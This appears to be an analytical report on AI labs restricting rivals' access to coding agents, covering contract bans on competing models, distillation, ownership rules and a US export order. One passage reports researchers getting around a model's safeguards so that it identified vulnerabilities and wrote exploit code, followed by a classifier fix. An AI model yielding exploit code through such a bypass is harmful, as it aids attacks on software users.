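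Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

For its own coding, OpenAI could fall back on Codex. It released GPT‑5 on 7 August, nine days after losing access. It's tempting to conclude that Claude Code had not mattered much, but the model must have been almost finished by the end of July. Suppose that Claude Code had made OpenAI's researchers 20% faster than they were with their own tools. Over nine days they would have lost

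9 × 0.2 = 1.8 days

of work, which nobody outside the company could have noticed. Any larger effect would have built up over the following months and delayed later models, and by then OpenAI had much better agents of its own.

### xAI's engineers inside Cursor

xAI is the only follower lab where someone is known to have said that losing the tool would hurt. In January 2026, xAI's engineers found that they could no longer use Claude to write code in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that the block seemed to come from a new policy that Anthropic was applying to its major competitors, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* (2026). xAI appears to have had no warning.

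"We will get a hit on productivity," Wu wrote, adding that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes the message, which the reporter Kylie Robison published. Wu was in a good position to know how much the engineers relied on Claude, but this was a prediction made in the first days after the cutoff, and it didn't estimate the size of the hit. Impressions of how AI affects productivity can also be wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

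The case also shows that a leader can refuse a particular buyer who comes through an intermediary. Anthropic blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude in Cursor without blocking Cursor's other customers. An engineer with a private account might have been harder to find, but a lab can hardly rely on private accounts if it wants hundreds of people to use an agent on confidential code.

Wu's forecast about an in-house product came true, though at great expense and surely not only because of Anthropic. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February. By July, Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, a model built jointly with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). In August, seven months after xAI's engineers lost access to Claude in Cursor, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker for about $60 billion.

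The relationship between supplier and customer had also changed by then. In early May, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reported that Anthropic was renting a good part of SpaceX's computing capacity. Anthropic badly needed chips because it had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold, and they had grown closer to eightyfold. Hanson expected this kind of mutual dependence to keep competitors close, though here the leader needed something from the follower.

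### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed shutting off access on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, whereas Windsurf had received less than a week. Cursor would keep the existing models until the shutoff but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

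OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* states that the company acted because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its examples were a contract with Twitter, broken after Musk bought the platform, and xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Musk had acknowledged in court. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor also let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, so it might have lost the right to cancel if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

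Distillation is a concern because Cursor passes its users' requests to a model and returns the answers, so its owner may be able to record both, depending on the contract and the users' privacy settings. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), Cursor had roughly a million paying users. A follower that owned such an editor could collect far more of a leader's outputs than its own engineers would ever generate by using the model, and those outputs would come from real programming work. Nobody has shown that SpaceX did this or planned to.

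Truell, by then an executive at SpaceX, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" and that the companies were talking. Cursor's users could connect their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices or install OpenAI's extension in the editor, and Cursor still offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX itself.

Anthropic's response was almost the opposite of its treatment of Windsurf. Within hours, its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would devote more computing power to Claude inside Cursor, The State of AI reported. Kaplan's objection to selling Claude to OpenAI seems to apply equally to a product owned by the maker of Grok. But Anthropic stood to win business from Cursor's users, who were about to lose a competing supplier, and it was already renting chips from SpaceX. When one leading lab refuses a customer, the others have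 more reason to serve it. Brown's promise covered only Claude inside Cursor, and whether Anthropic has let xAI's own researchers use Claude again does not appear to be public.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. It extended the 12 November deadline when the day came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build that week, now has the whole GPT‑6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal is meant to bring Astra to more developers and businesses.

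OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two companies, which suggests that the protections include software controls as well as contract terms. The August notice may therefore have served as a bargaining position, whether or not OpenAI intended it as one. Cursor's main loss was probably a delay in getting OpenAI's new models, which users with their own OpenAI accounts could avoid.

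### Google's exceptions for DeepMind

Some followers limit their own use of a leader's agent before the leader imposes any limit. In April 2026, Google did not let most employees use Claude Code or Codex, for security reasons, but they could request an exception if they had a business case. Some Google DeepMind teams used Claude Code anyway, including teams working on the Gemini model, internal applications and open-source models. Former employees described this to Bloomberg, whose report appears in The Star as *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026).

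People building Google's most important model used Claude Code even though Google had its own coding agents, which is good evidence that a large lab saw value in a competitor's agent. Google's staff could use its own agents without sending confidential code to another company. Google had also paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's technology and some of Windsurf's staff, and then released a coding platform called Antigravity. One former employee's explanation was that the best people should have the best tool, "even inside Google".

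Besides its quality, Claude Code may have attracted engineers because it avoided Google's capacity limits. Those who tried Google's internal tools often ran into these limits because other projects were competing for the same chips, so Claude Code would have helped even if it had been no better than Google's agents. It is unclear from the employees' accounts how many people had exceptions and how much they used them.

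Google also had a reason to keep most of its staff on its own tools. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, argued that a company that wins at coding this year gets the raw data it needs to build the best model next year. When a Google engineer uses Claude Code, Google gets finished work but misses a chance to learn where its own agent fails. This is a trade-off for a follower with a weak agent, because the engineers who would gain most from switching are also the ones whose complaints would most help the people improving the in-house tool.

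That same month, the programmer Steve Yegge claimed that Google had fallen far behind in its use of coding agents. Google disputed this in a reply quoted by Willison (2026), saying that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agents every week and had access to custom models and tools. Yegge repeated the criticism a week later. The 40,000 figure is compatible with both positions because it doesn't measure how much the agents help the engineers who use them.

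### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's decision looks similar to Google's but has less to do with AI research. The company gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025 and began cancelling most of the licences in May 2026. The affected division, which makes Windows, Outlook, Teams and other products, was due to stop using it by late June. Developers had to move to Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that the developers had preferred Claude Code and that Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features.

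The official reason was consolidation. Rajesh Jha, who ran the division, wrote that Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to adapt the tool to its own code and security requirements. Sources also mentioned cost, because Microsoft's financial year ended on 30 June. Angelo (2026) likewise treated the cancellation as an example of companies that encourage staff to use as much AI as possible and then struggle with the consequences.

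Copilot CLI still offered Anthropic's models, so Microsoft's developers lost Anthropic's harness but not Claude. Comparing the same developers' output on the same kind of work, with the same model, before and after June would give a rough measure of how much the harness contributes. Microsoft does not appear to have published such a comparison.

In June, Microsoft also restricted employees' use of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was willing to sell access but required that traffic be stored, which Microsoft found too risky. Microsoft's lawyers were considering the risk to customer data, internal code and confidential information, according to Sina's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese account of how the big AI companies have begun to guard against one another.

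The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because the agents' output might get into its training data, which could cause "serious escalations with partner companies". Meta's engineers were relying on these expensive outside agents to build the in-house agents meant to replace them. The memo suggests that a supplier's terms can slow a follower down even if the supplier never cuts off access, because the follower's own managers stop work that might be allowed.

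### How much research the labs lost

The closest case to a reported loss also involves Meta, and it resulted from a shortage. Google began rationing Meta's use of Gemini around March 2026, which delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to Sina's relay of a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report. Meta also told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. The length of the delays and the nature of the projects are unknown. The projects may have been products that need Gemini to run, rather than research that Gemini was speeding up.

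In the other cases, the loss depends less on how good the missing agent was than on how much better it was than the next one available. The illustrative speeds from the earlier section on leads give an idea of the range. Suppose that xAI worked at 1.5 times its old pace with Claude, and that it took the lab six months to get an equally good agent. If the best agent it could use in the meantime gave it a pace of 1.4, it lost

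(1.5 − 1.4) × 6 = 0.6 months

of work, which it could make up in about 12 days once it was back at 1.5 times its old pace. If it had no agent at all in those six months, it lost three months of work and would need two months to make it up. xAI was probably much nearer the first figure, since Cursor offered other labs' models and xAI had its own, though those other labs might have objected as well.

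A single leader can therefore do only limited damage by refusing a follower while others sell something similar. Windsurf still had Gemini, OpenAI had Codex, and Cursor had Claude and Grok. The damage would be much greater if all the leaders refused the same lab at once, or if the leader that refused had the only agent capable of some kind of work. Neither happened in any of the four cut-offs. Three of them also happened before mid-2026, when agents were less useful for research than they are now, so a similar cut-off today could do a lab more harm.

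People used a competitor's agent despite the drawbacks, which is indirect evidence that it helped them. Google's Gemini teams accepted a security risk, Microsoft's developers chose Claude Code over their employer's own product, and OpenAI's technical staff, if Anthropic is right, used Claude Code despite a contract term against it. These choices suggest that the agent was better than the alternative, or at least more pleasant to use, but they don't show how large the difference was.

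Some of the people building Gemini had Claude Code by April 2026, but in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This is weak evidence that buying an agent isn't enough to transform a follower's research. Perhaps only a few people had access, and the lab's own agents were also improving, so the effect of Claude Code can't be separated from theirs.

Google could isolate that effect with a randomised comparison like METR's November pilot. If more teams applied for Claude Code than Google would approve, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how quickly the winners and losers finished their experiments.

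## Contract terms against building competing models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a competing-model clause in their contracts, which forbids customers to use the service to build or train rival models. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken its clause in 2025. Taken literally, the clause rules out much of the work a follower would want an agent to do, including writing training code. The sellers have mostly enforced it by closing accounts, and it is doubtful that they could win much in court.

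### What each seller forbids

The table compares four contracts for businesses and developers: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and Google Cloud's service terms (2025).

| Contract | What the customer must not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Anything Anthropic expressly approves; fine-tuning through Anthropic's own service |
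| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None in the clause |
| Google Cloud | Use the service or its outputs to develop "a similar or competing product or service"; use outputs to create similar models or to replace a Google model | Fine-tuning Google's own models; using the Vertex AI platform without Google's pretrained models |

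OpenAI and Google have since reissued their contracts and kept the ban. OpenAI's current agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. In July 2026, Sina described the same ban on using outputs to build competing models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* shows the ban in Google's March 2026 version.

Anthropic restricts what customers may use Claude for, even if none of Claude's text ends up in the product. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the text its models produce, and only if they use it to make a model. Google Cloud has both kinds of restriction, but its last exception lets a follower rent Google's machines and training tools to build a rival to Gemini, as long as it doesn't use Gemini to do so.

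Switching to a personal account doesn't exempt an engineer from the ban. OpenAI's consumer terms for the EU, which ConductAtlas reproduces in part, forbid using output to develop competing models, without the exception for classifiers. They also forbid extracting output automatically. Anthropic bars consumers from developing competing products and services, much as it does businesses. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once went further and banned using its services to develop any machine learning model, competing or not.

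Of the three companies, only Google has a written exception for benchmarking. Google Cloud's customers may test its services, and they may publish the results if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let Google test their own public products in return. They need Google's consent to run tests on behalf of a very large cloud provider. Anthropic told WIRED in 2025, in a statement Slashdot quotes, that it would keep access open for benchmarking, but it has not written that promise into its terms. Even with a right to run tests, a lab that compares its model with Claude to decide what to fix next is arguably using Claude to build a competing product.

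### How the terms apply in four cases

None of the four contracts forbids an engineer at a rival lab from having an agent fix a web page that advertises jobs. Anthropic's and Google Cloud's contracts probably do forbid having it fix the page where people use the lab's chatbot, since the chatbot is a competing product. OpenAI's business agreement and the Gemini API terms allow both because they only ban developing models.

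The same engineer then asks for code to pretrain the lab's next model. Anthropic's and Google's terms clearly forbid this. OpenAI's probably do too, since the code is output and the lab is using it to develop a competing model. OpenAI's use of "develop" rather than "train" suggests that the ban applies even if the model never trains on the code, although the lab could argue that it covers only distillation, because both exceptions concern training a model on outputs. On the broader reading, a follower breaks all three companies' terms by using their agents to speed up its model research, even if it never uses their answers as training data.

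The terms are less clear about an academic who fine-tunes a small open model on a leader's answers. None of the clauses exempts research, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines what counts as competing. A model that one research group uses to study reasoning takes no customers from either company, but a general assistant that anyone can download might. Google Cloud's clause is stricter because it covers any new model that is similar to one of Google's. Training a small chat model on Gemini's answers could break that rule even if nobody outside the university used the model.

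A company that wants a narrow classifier can run into the same rule. It might pay for a leader's model to sort 100,000 customer emails into complaints, orders and questions, then train a small classifier on the results so that it no longer has to pay. OpenAI expressly allows this if the classifier stays inside the company. Anthropic probably wouldn't object either, although Claude can also sort emails and Anthropic's terms have no exception for classifiers. Google Cloud forbids customers to use outputs to replace a Google model "directly or indirectly", as this company is doing, so the company could break the contract without intending to build a rival to Gemini. It could fine-tune one of Google's models instead, but then it would remain Google's customer.

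### What a supplier can see

To enforce the ban, a seller has to find out what the customer is doing. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and Anthropic can ask a customer to help verify its identity and how it uses the service. But a request usually shows the seller what the task is, not why the customer wants it done. Code that spreads a training run over many chips looks much the same whether it comes from a rival lab or a university, and the classifier company's 100,000 requests could be mistaken for distillation. The seller may learn more from the customer's identity, payment details and pattern of use than from any single request.

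A follower that buys through another company is harder to monitor. Anthropic (2024) bound customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud to almost the same clause. However, under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to what customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds send to Claude or get back. The exception is traffic to what it calls Covered Models, which Anthropic can store and review on any cloud, even for customers whose data it had promised not to store. The 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic appears to rest on this provision. Anthropic can therefore look for breaches in a follower's use of a Covered Model through Amazon, but not in its use of other Claude models there.

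OpenAI makes its customers responsible for the people who use their products, and forbids customers to sell or transfer their API keys. A company that resells OpenAI's models through a code editor must not let its users break the ban on building competing models, but it may know no more than OpenAI does about why a user wants a piece of code.

### Closing an account and going to court

A provider needs much less proof to close an account than to win a lawsuit. Google Cloud can suspend or end a customer's use of its AI services immediately on "any suspected violation" of the ban on competing products. Anthropic can suspend access only if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, but it can end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks the agreement, but it normally has to give the customer 30 days to fix the breach before ending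 the contract over it.

Damages are harder to recover because Anthropic's contract excludes lost profits and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A lab that had paid $10 million in that period would owe at most another $10 million, however much its own model had improved. That is about the list price of all the traffic in the three distillation campaigns Anthropic described. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, so a court might not apply it to a customer that used fraudulent accounts.

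OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives it more scope to claim damages. The exclusion of lost profits doesn't protect a customer that breaks the restrictions, and the liability cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. In principle, OpenAI could claim the profits it lost to a model that a rival deliberately built with OpenAI's outputs. But it would have to show how much of the model's success came from those outputs, and experts disagree widely about how much distillation helps.

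Both companies can also ask a court to order a customer to stop. Other disputes go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that no company had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although users often broke them. Arbitration can be kept private, so there may have been disputes that the public doesn't know about.

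It is also unclear whether the ban still applies to outputs a customer has already collected once its contract ends. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists the ban among the terms that continue after the contract ends, but Anthropic also continues any term that must survive to serve its purpose, which might include this one. A former customer could argue that it may train on its stored outputs, particularly since both companies give customers ownership of them.

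### Doubts about the ban itself

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the ban would be enforceable even against a customer that admitted breaking it. An AI company probably has no copyright in what its model writes, and Anthropic and OpenAI give customers whatever rights they have in the outputs, "if any". A customer that trains a rival model on those outputs is therefore unlikely to infringe the seller's copyright, so the seller has to rely mainly on the contract.

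In the United States, state law governs contracts, but federal copyright law can override it. Some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect, because enforcing it would recreate a right Congress chose not to grant. Other courts are more willing to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley think federal laws against hacking and breaking copy protection would help the sellers only a little.

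A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If a programmer posts Claude's answers on a public website and a rival lab collects them, the lab hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms. The lab can therefore lawfully get some training material this way, though probably not millions of answers to prompts it chose.

These doubts apply more to distillation than to research. A lab that has an agent write its training code is using a service, and Henderson and Lemley note that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. Anthropic's ban, which limits what customers may use the service for, may therefore be easier to enforce than OpenAI's limits on text that the customer owns. Henderson and Lemley still expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, since judges can reject a term that conflicts with competition law or other public policy. They would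 rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than let companies do so by contract.

Even if a court ruled the ban unenforceable, a follower would not gain a right to buy the leader's tools. It might avoid damages for past use but still lose its account.

### Competition law on refusing to sell

Competition law could force a leader to sell to a follower only in unusual circumstances. American companies are generally free to choose their customers. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a dominant ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Court said that case was at or near the limit of what the law forbids. A follower that lost access to Claude would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which is difficult while OpenAI and Google sell similar agents.

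Antitrust law is stricter when competitors act together, so leaders that agreed to refuse service to the same lab would face far more legal risk than a leader that refused on its own.

European courts give somewhat more help to a rival that has been refused access. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Android Auto, Google's software for cars. It held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by shutting out a rival's app, even if the rival could do business without the platform. A follower could argue that an API sold to businesses everywhere is such a platform, but it would still have to prove that the seller was dominant.

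### Meta's caution and other labs' lack of it

Meta has changed how it builds models because of these terms, whatever a court might decide about them. The internal limits on Claude Code and Codex that The Information revealed in June had been in force since May, according to CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026). Meta imposed them because it was concerned that engineers might distil a competitor's model by accident, not because of the agents' cost or the engineers' productivity. A spokesperson said Meta had always had strict rules on outside AI tools and wanted its engineers to use the tools responsibly. Sina suggests that big companies must now be able to prove their innocence, which would be hard for Meta once a supplier's outputs were mixed into its training data.

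Meta has a lot to lose by breaching these terms. It depends on other companies' models for some of its work, has the money to pay damages, and employs thousands of people who might reveal a breach. But the limits it sets itself seem narrower than the contractual bans. Meta paused tasks that risked distillation, while its engineers kept using outside agents to build in-house replacements. Anthropic's standard terms forbid that without its approval. Meta may have negotiated permission, or it may expect its suppliers to object only to distillation. Its caution is therefore good evidence that the terms discourage distillation at a large, careful company, but weaker evidence that they stop such a company from using agents in its research.

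The terms are less effective against labs that are willing to break them. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distillation had thousands of fraudulent accounts, so closing any one of them did the labs little harm, and Anthropic would have trouble collecting damages in China. OpenAI made a new agreement with Musk's company in December even though Musk had admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

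These terms put careful followers at a disadvantage. If Meta pauses work that a less careful lab continues, Meta falls behind that lab, while the leader gains protection only from Meta. To slow down the less careful lab, the leader has to find out who is behind each account or limit what the model will do.

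## Bans by ownership, country and nationality

A company's ownership and location are easier to check than its reason for wanting a piece of code. Anthropic refuses to serve companies under Chinese control wherever they are, while OpenAI and Google mainly go by the customer's location. In June 2026 the US government went further and barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, which took the models off the market for almost three weeks. Chinese labs were still using Claude in the first half of 2026 despite Anthropic's ban, according to visitors, employees and a former ByteDance researcher.

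### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's terms already ruled out use in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic closed that loophole on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose ownership puts them under control from places where Claude is not sold, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places.

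One of Anthropic's reasons was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a company would find this hard to resist even if its staff worked abroad and wanted to resist. Anthropic also said that these companies might use Claude to develop applications that end up serving the Chinese military. Finally, it said that Chinese companies could use Claude to advance their own AI, for instance by distillation, and then compete worldwide with American and allied companies.

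The rule is a poorly targeted way to slow down rival labs. It shuts out a Chinese shoe manufacturer that has never trained a model, but not OpenAI or xAI, which Anthropic had to refuse on other grounds. However, Anthropic needs much less evidence to apply this rule than to apply the competing-model clause, because it doesn't have to show what the customer did with the code.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also accepted that competitors might win the lost business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic could afford the loss, having just raised $13 billion. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China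 for 15 years, told AFP that no major US AI company had formally and publicly imposed such a ban before. In the AFP report carried by RTÉ, Cook expected only a modest commercial effect at first, partly because Chinese companies were already choosing Chinese AI. Later accounts suggest that many programmers at Chinese AI labs were not choosing it.

### Two subsidiaries in Singapore

Anthropic would refuse to serve a Singapore subsidiary that is 60% owned by a Chinese AI company, even if all the subsidiary's staff and computers were in Singapore.

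If the Chinese company owns only 40%, the subsidiary passes the 50% test but could still fail the broader test of control. If a single Singaporean investor holds the other 60% and appoints the board, that investor controls the subsidiary and the rule allows the sale. If thousands of small shareholders hold the other 60%, or the Chinese company's shares carry extra votes, the Chinese company may control the subsidiary with its 40%, and Anthropic can refuse to sell. Anthropic can presumably also refuse if a second Chinese company owns another 20%, because the two together own more than half.

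Ownership through other companies is harder to count. If the Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which in turn owns 60% of the subsidiary, its share of the subsidiary's profits is

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

But it can outvote the other owners at both levels, so the subsidiary would probably fail the control test. To apply the rule to such cases, Anthropic must know about voting rights and shareholders that a customer may not disclose when it opens an account.

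A subsidiary that passes still faces limits on using Claude if it builds models that compete with Anthropic's, because the competing-model clause applies to it as it would to an American lab.

### How OpenAI and Google decide

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API and may block accounts that use it anywhere else. It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, if it can apply its safeguards there and monitor how they use its models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that a customer's nationality alone should not determine access. Google sells its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong, among other markets, under policies that forbid distillation. Neither company's stated policy would automatically exclude either subsidiary in the example.

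In July 2026 both companies confirmed that they were supplying Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which summarises the Financial Times' investigation. The sales were legal. All three parent companies build their own models, and the Pentagon has put all three on a list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the decision "arbitrary and capricious".

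A Chinese follower that Anthropic refuses to serve may therefore be able to buy from two other leaders. Anthropic's rule can still hurt the follower if Claude is the best agent for its work, but it loses only the difference between Claude and the next best agent, as xAI did.

OpenAI relies on detecting misuse after a customer has access. In June, it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported the activity to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it. Such monitoring may catch distillation, but it does little to keep a lab from using the API to speed up its research.

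### The US order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

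Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals, including its own employees, used the models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of laws on the transfer of sensitive technology. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that export controls had until then applied mainly to chips and other hardware. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

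The government's stated reason for the order was national security, in particular the risk of cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. The government did not publicly justify the order on the grounds that Fable 5 might help rival labs with their research.

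On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, mainly for cyberdefence. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. The same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners.

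Fable 5 came back slightly less useful for programming. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It does so more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 then answers those requests instead.

The order probably had little effect on the race between labs. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few teams can have come to depend on it. In the terms of the earlier example, a follower whose pace fell from 1.5 to 1.4 for the 19 days would have lost

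19 × 0.1 = 1.9 days

of work. A permanent ban on foreign nationals could matter a great deal, but it would not simply protect the leader. A Canadian or British lab would lose the agent for nearly all its staff, while an American follower would lose it only for its foreign staff. The leader's own foreign researchers would lose it too.

### Vetting before release and proposals for wider controls

The order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The executive order set up a framework, which it describes as voluntary for developers, for the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before their public release. If a lab's staff use a new model while officials examine it, vetting could add as much as a month to the release gap for customers in every country. O'Brien quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bipartisan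 AI bill, who complained that appointees were choosing which companies got new models without any law or process.

In July, US rules still did not generally ban Chinese-owned companies from using advanced AI. The Next Web reports that direct access to a few models, including GPT‑5.6, Mythos and Fable, is blocked. For Fable, this seems to conflict with Anthropic's announcement that the government had lifted its controls. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the sales in Singapore renewed a debate about whether to restrict models as the US already restricts advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to keep the most advanced models from Chinese companies regardless of where they log in.

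That would turn something close to Anthropic's private rule into law. Anthropic has pressed for broader export controls on AI software. It has a commercial interest in them as well as a security argument, because OpenAI and Google can take the customers it refuses as long as only Anthropic applies an ownership test.

### What Chinese labs were using

Nathan Lambert visited most of China's leading labs in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that some researchers mentioned their own companies' coding tools, but all of them mentioned building with Claude. Surprisingly few mentioned Codex, although OpenAI's rules for Chinese-owned companies are looser. These programmers seem to have cared more about the quality of the agent than about the seller's policy.

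China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, confirms that they met technicians who used Claude Code to build their models. It also warns that the visitors spoke to only a few people at each company, all of whom were trying to make a good impression. The two accounts describe the same trip, so they are not independent. But the writer Afra Wang had separately met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu in January, and found none who used Chinese coding tools. Wang acknowledged that confirmation bias probably played a part.

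Zhang Chi worked on mathematical reasoning at Seed, ByteDance's main AI department, before moving to Peking University. In an April 2026 interview, Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang said that AI developers in China were generally using American agents. Asked whether Claude Code would partly build ByteDance's future models, Zhang said "I think so", adding that the company's international divisions could use it legally. That use could still break Anthropic's terms, which also apply to a Chinese company's foreign divisions.

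There is also evidence that companies paid for some of this use. The Financial Times reported in July that Ant Financial had given employees Claude accounts and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) adds that this reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but neither US nor Chinese law. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* attributes the information about ByteDance to five employees. Both companies employ many programmers who don't build models, so the report is better evidence that the ban was being evaded than of how much AI research Claude was doing. By then, Anthropic was stepping up its efforts to find and close such accounts.

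Zhang thought Chinese labs were falling further behind despite having access to the tools, mainly because they had too few chips to train new models quickly. He said ByteDance could complete a full round of training about every six months, while Google was rumoured to need three months. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the case in which labour cannot easily replace compute and a lab with few chips therefore gains little from buying an agent.

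Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would at least halve the pace of its releases, whereas falling back from an agent that gives a pace of 1.5 to one that gives 1.4 would slow a lab by only about 7%.

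### Alibaba's ban and Beijing's warning

Alibaba has also imposed a ban, telling its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July and putting it on a list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities" (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking*). In June, Anthropic had told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, compared with the 16 million it had attributed in February to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. After that, but before the ban, security researchers found hidden code in Claude Code that flagged users who appeared to be in China. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, called the code an experiment from March to prevent account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated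 China problem*.

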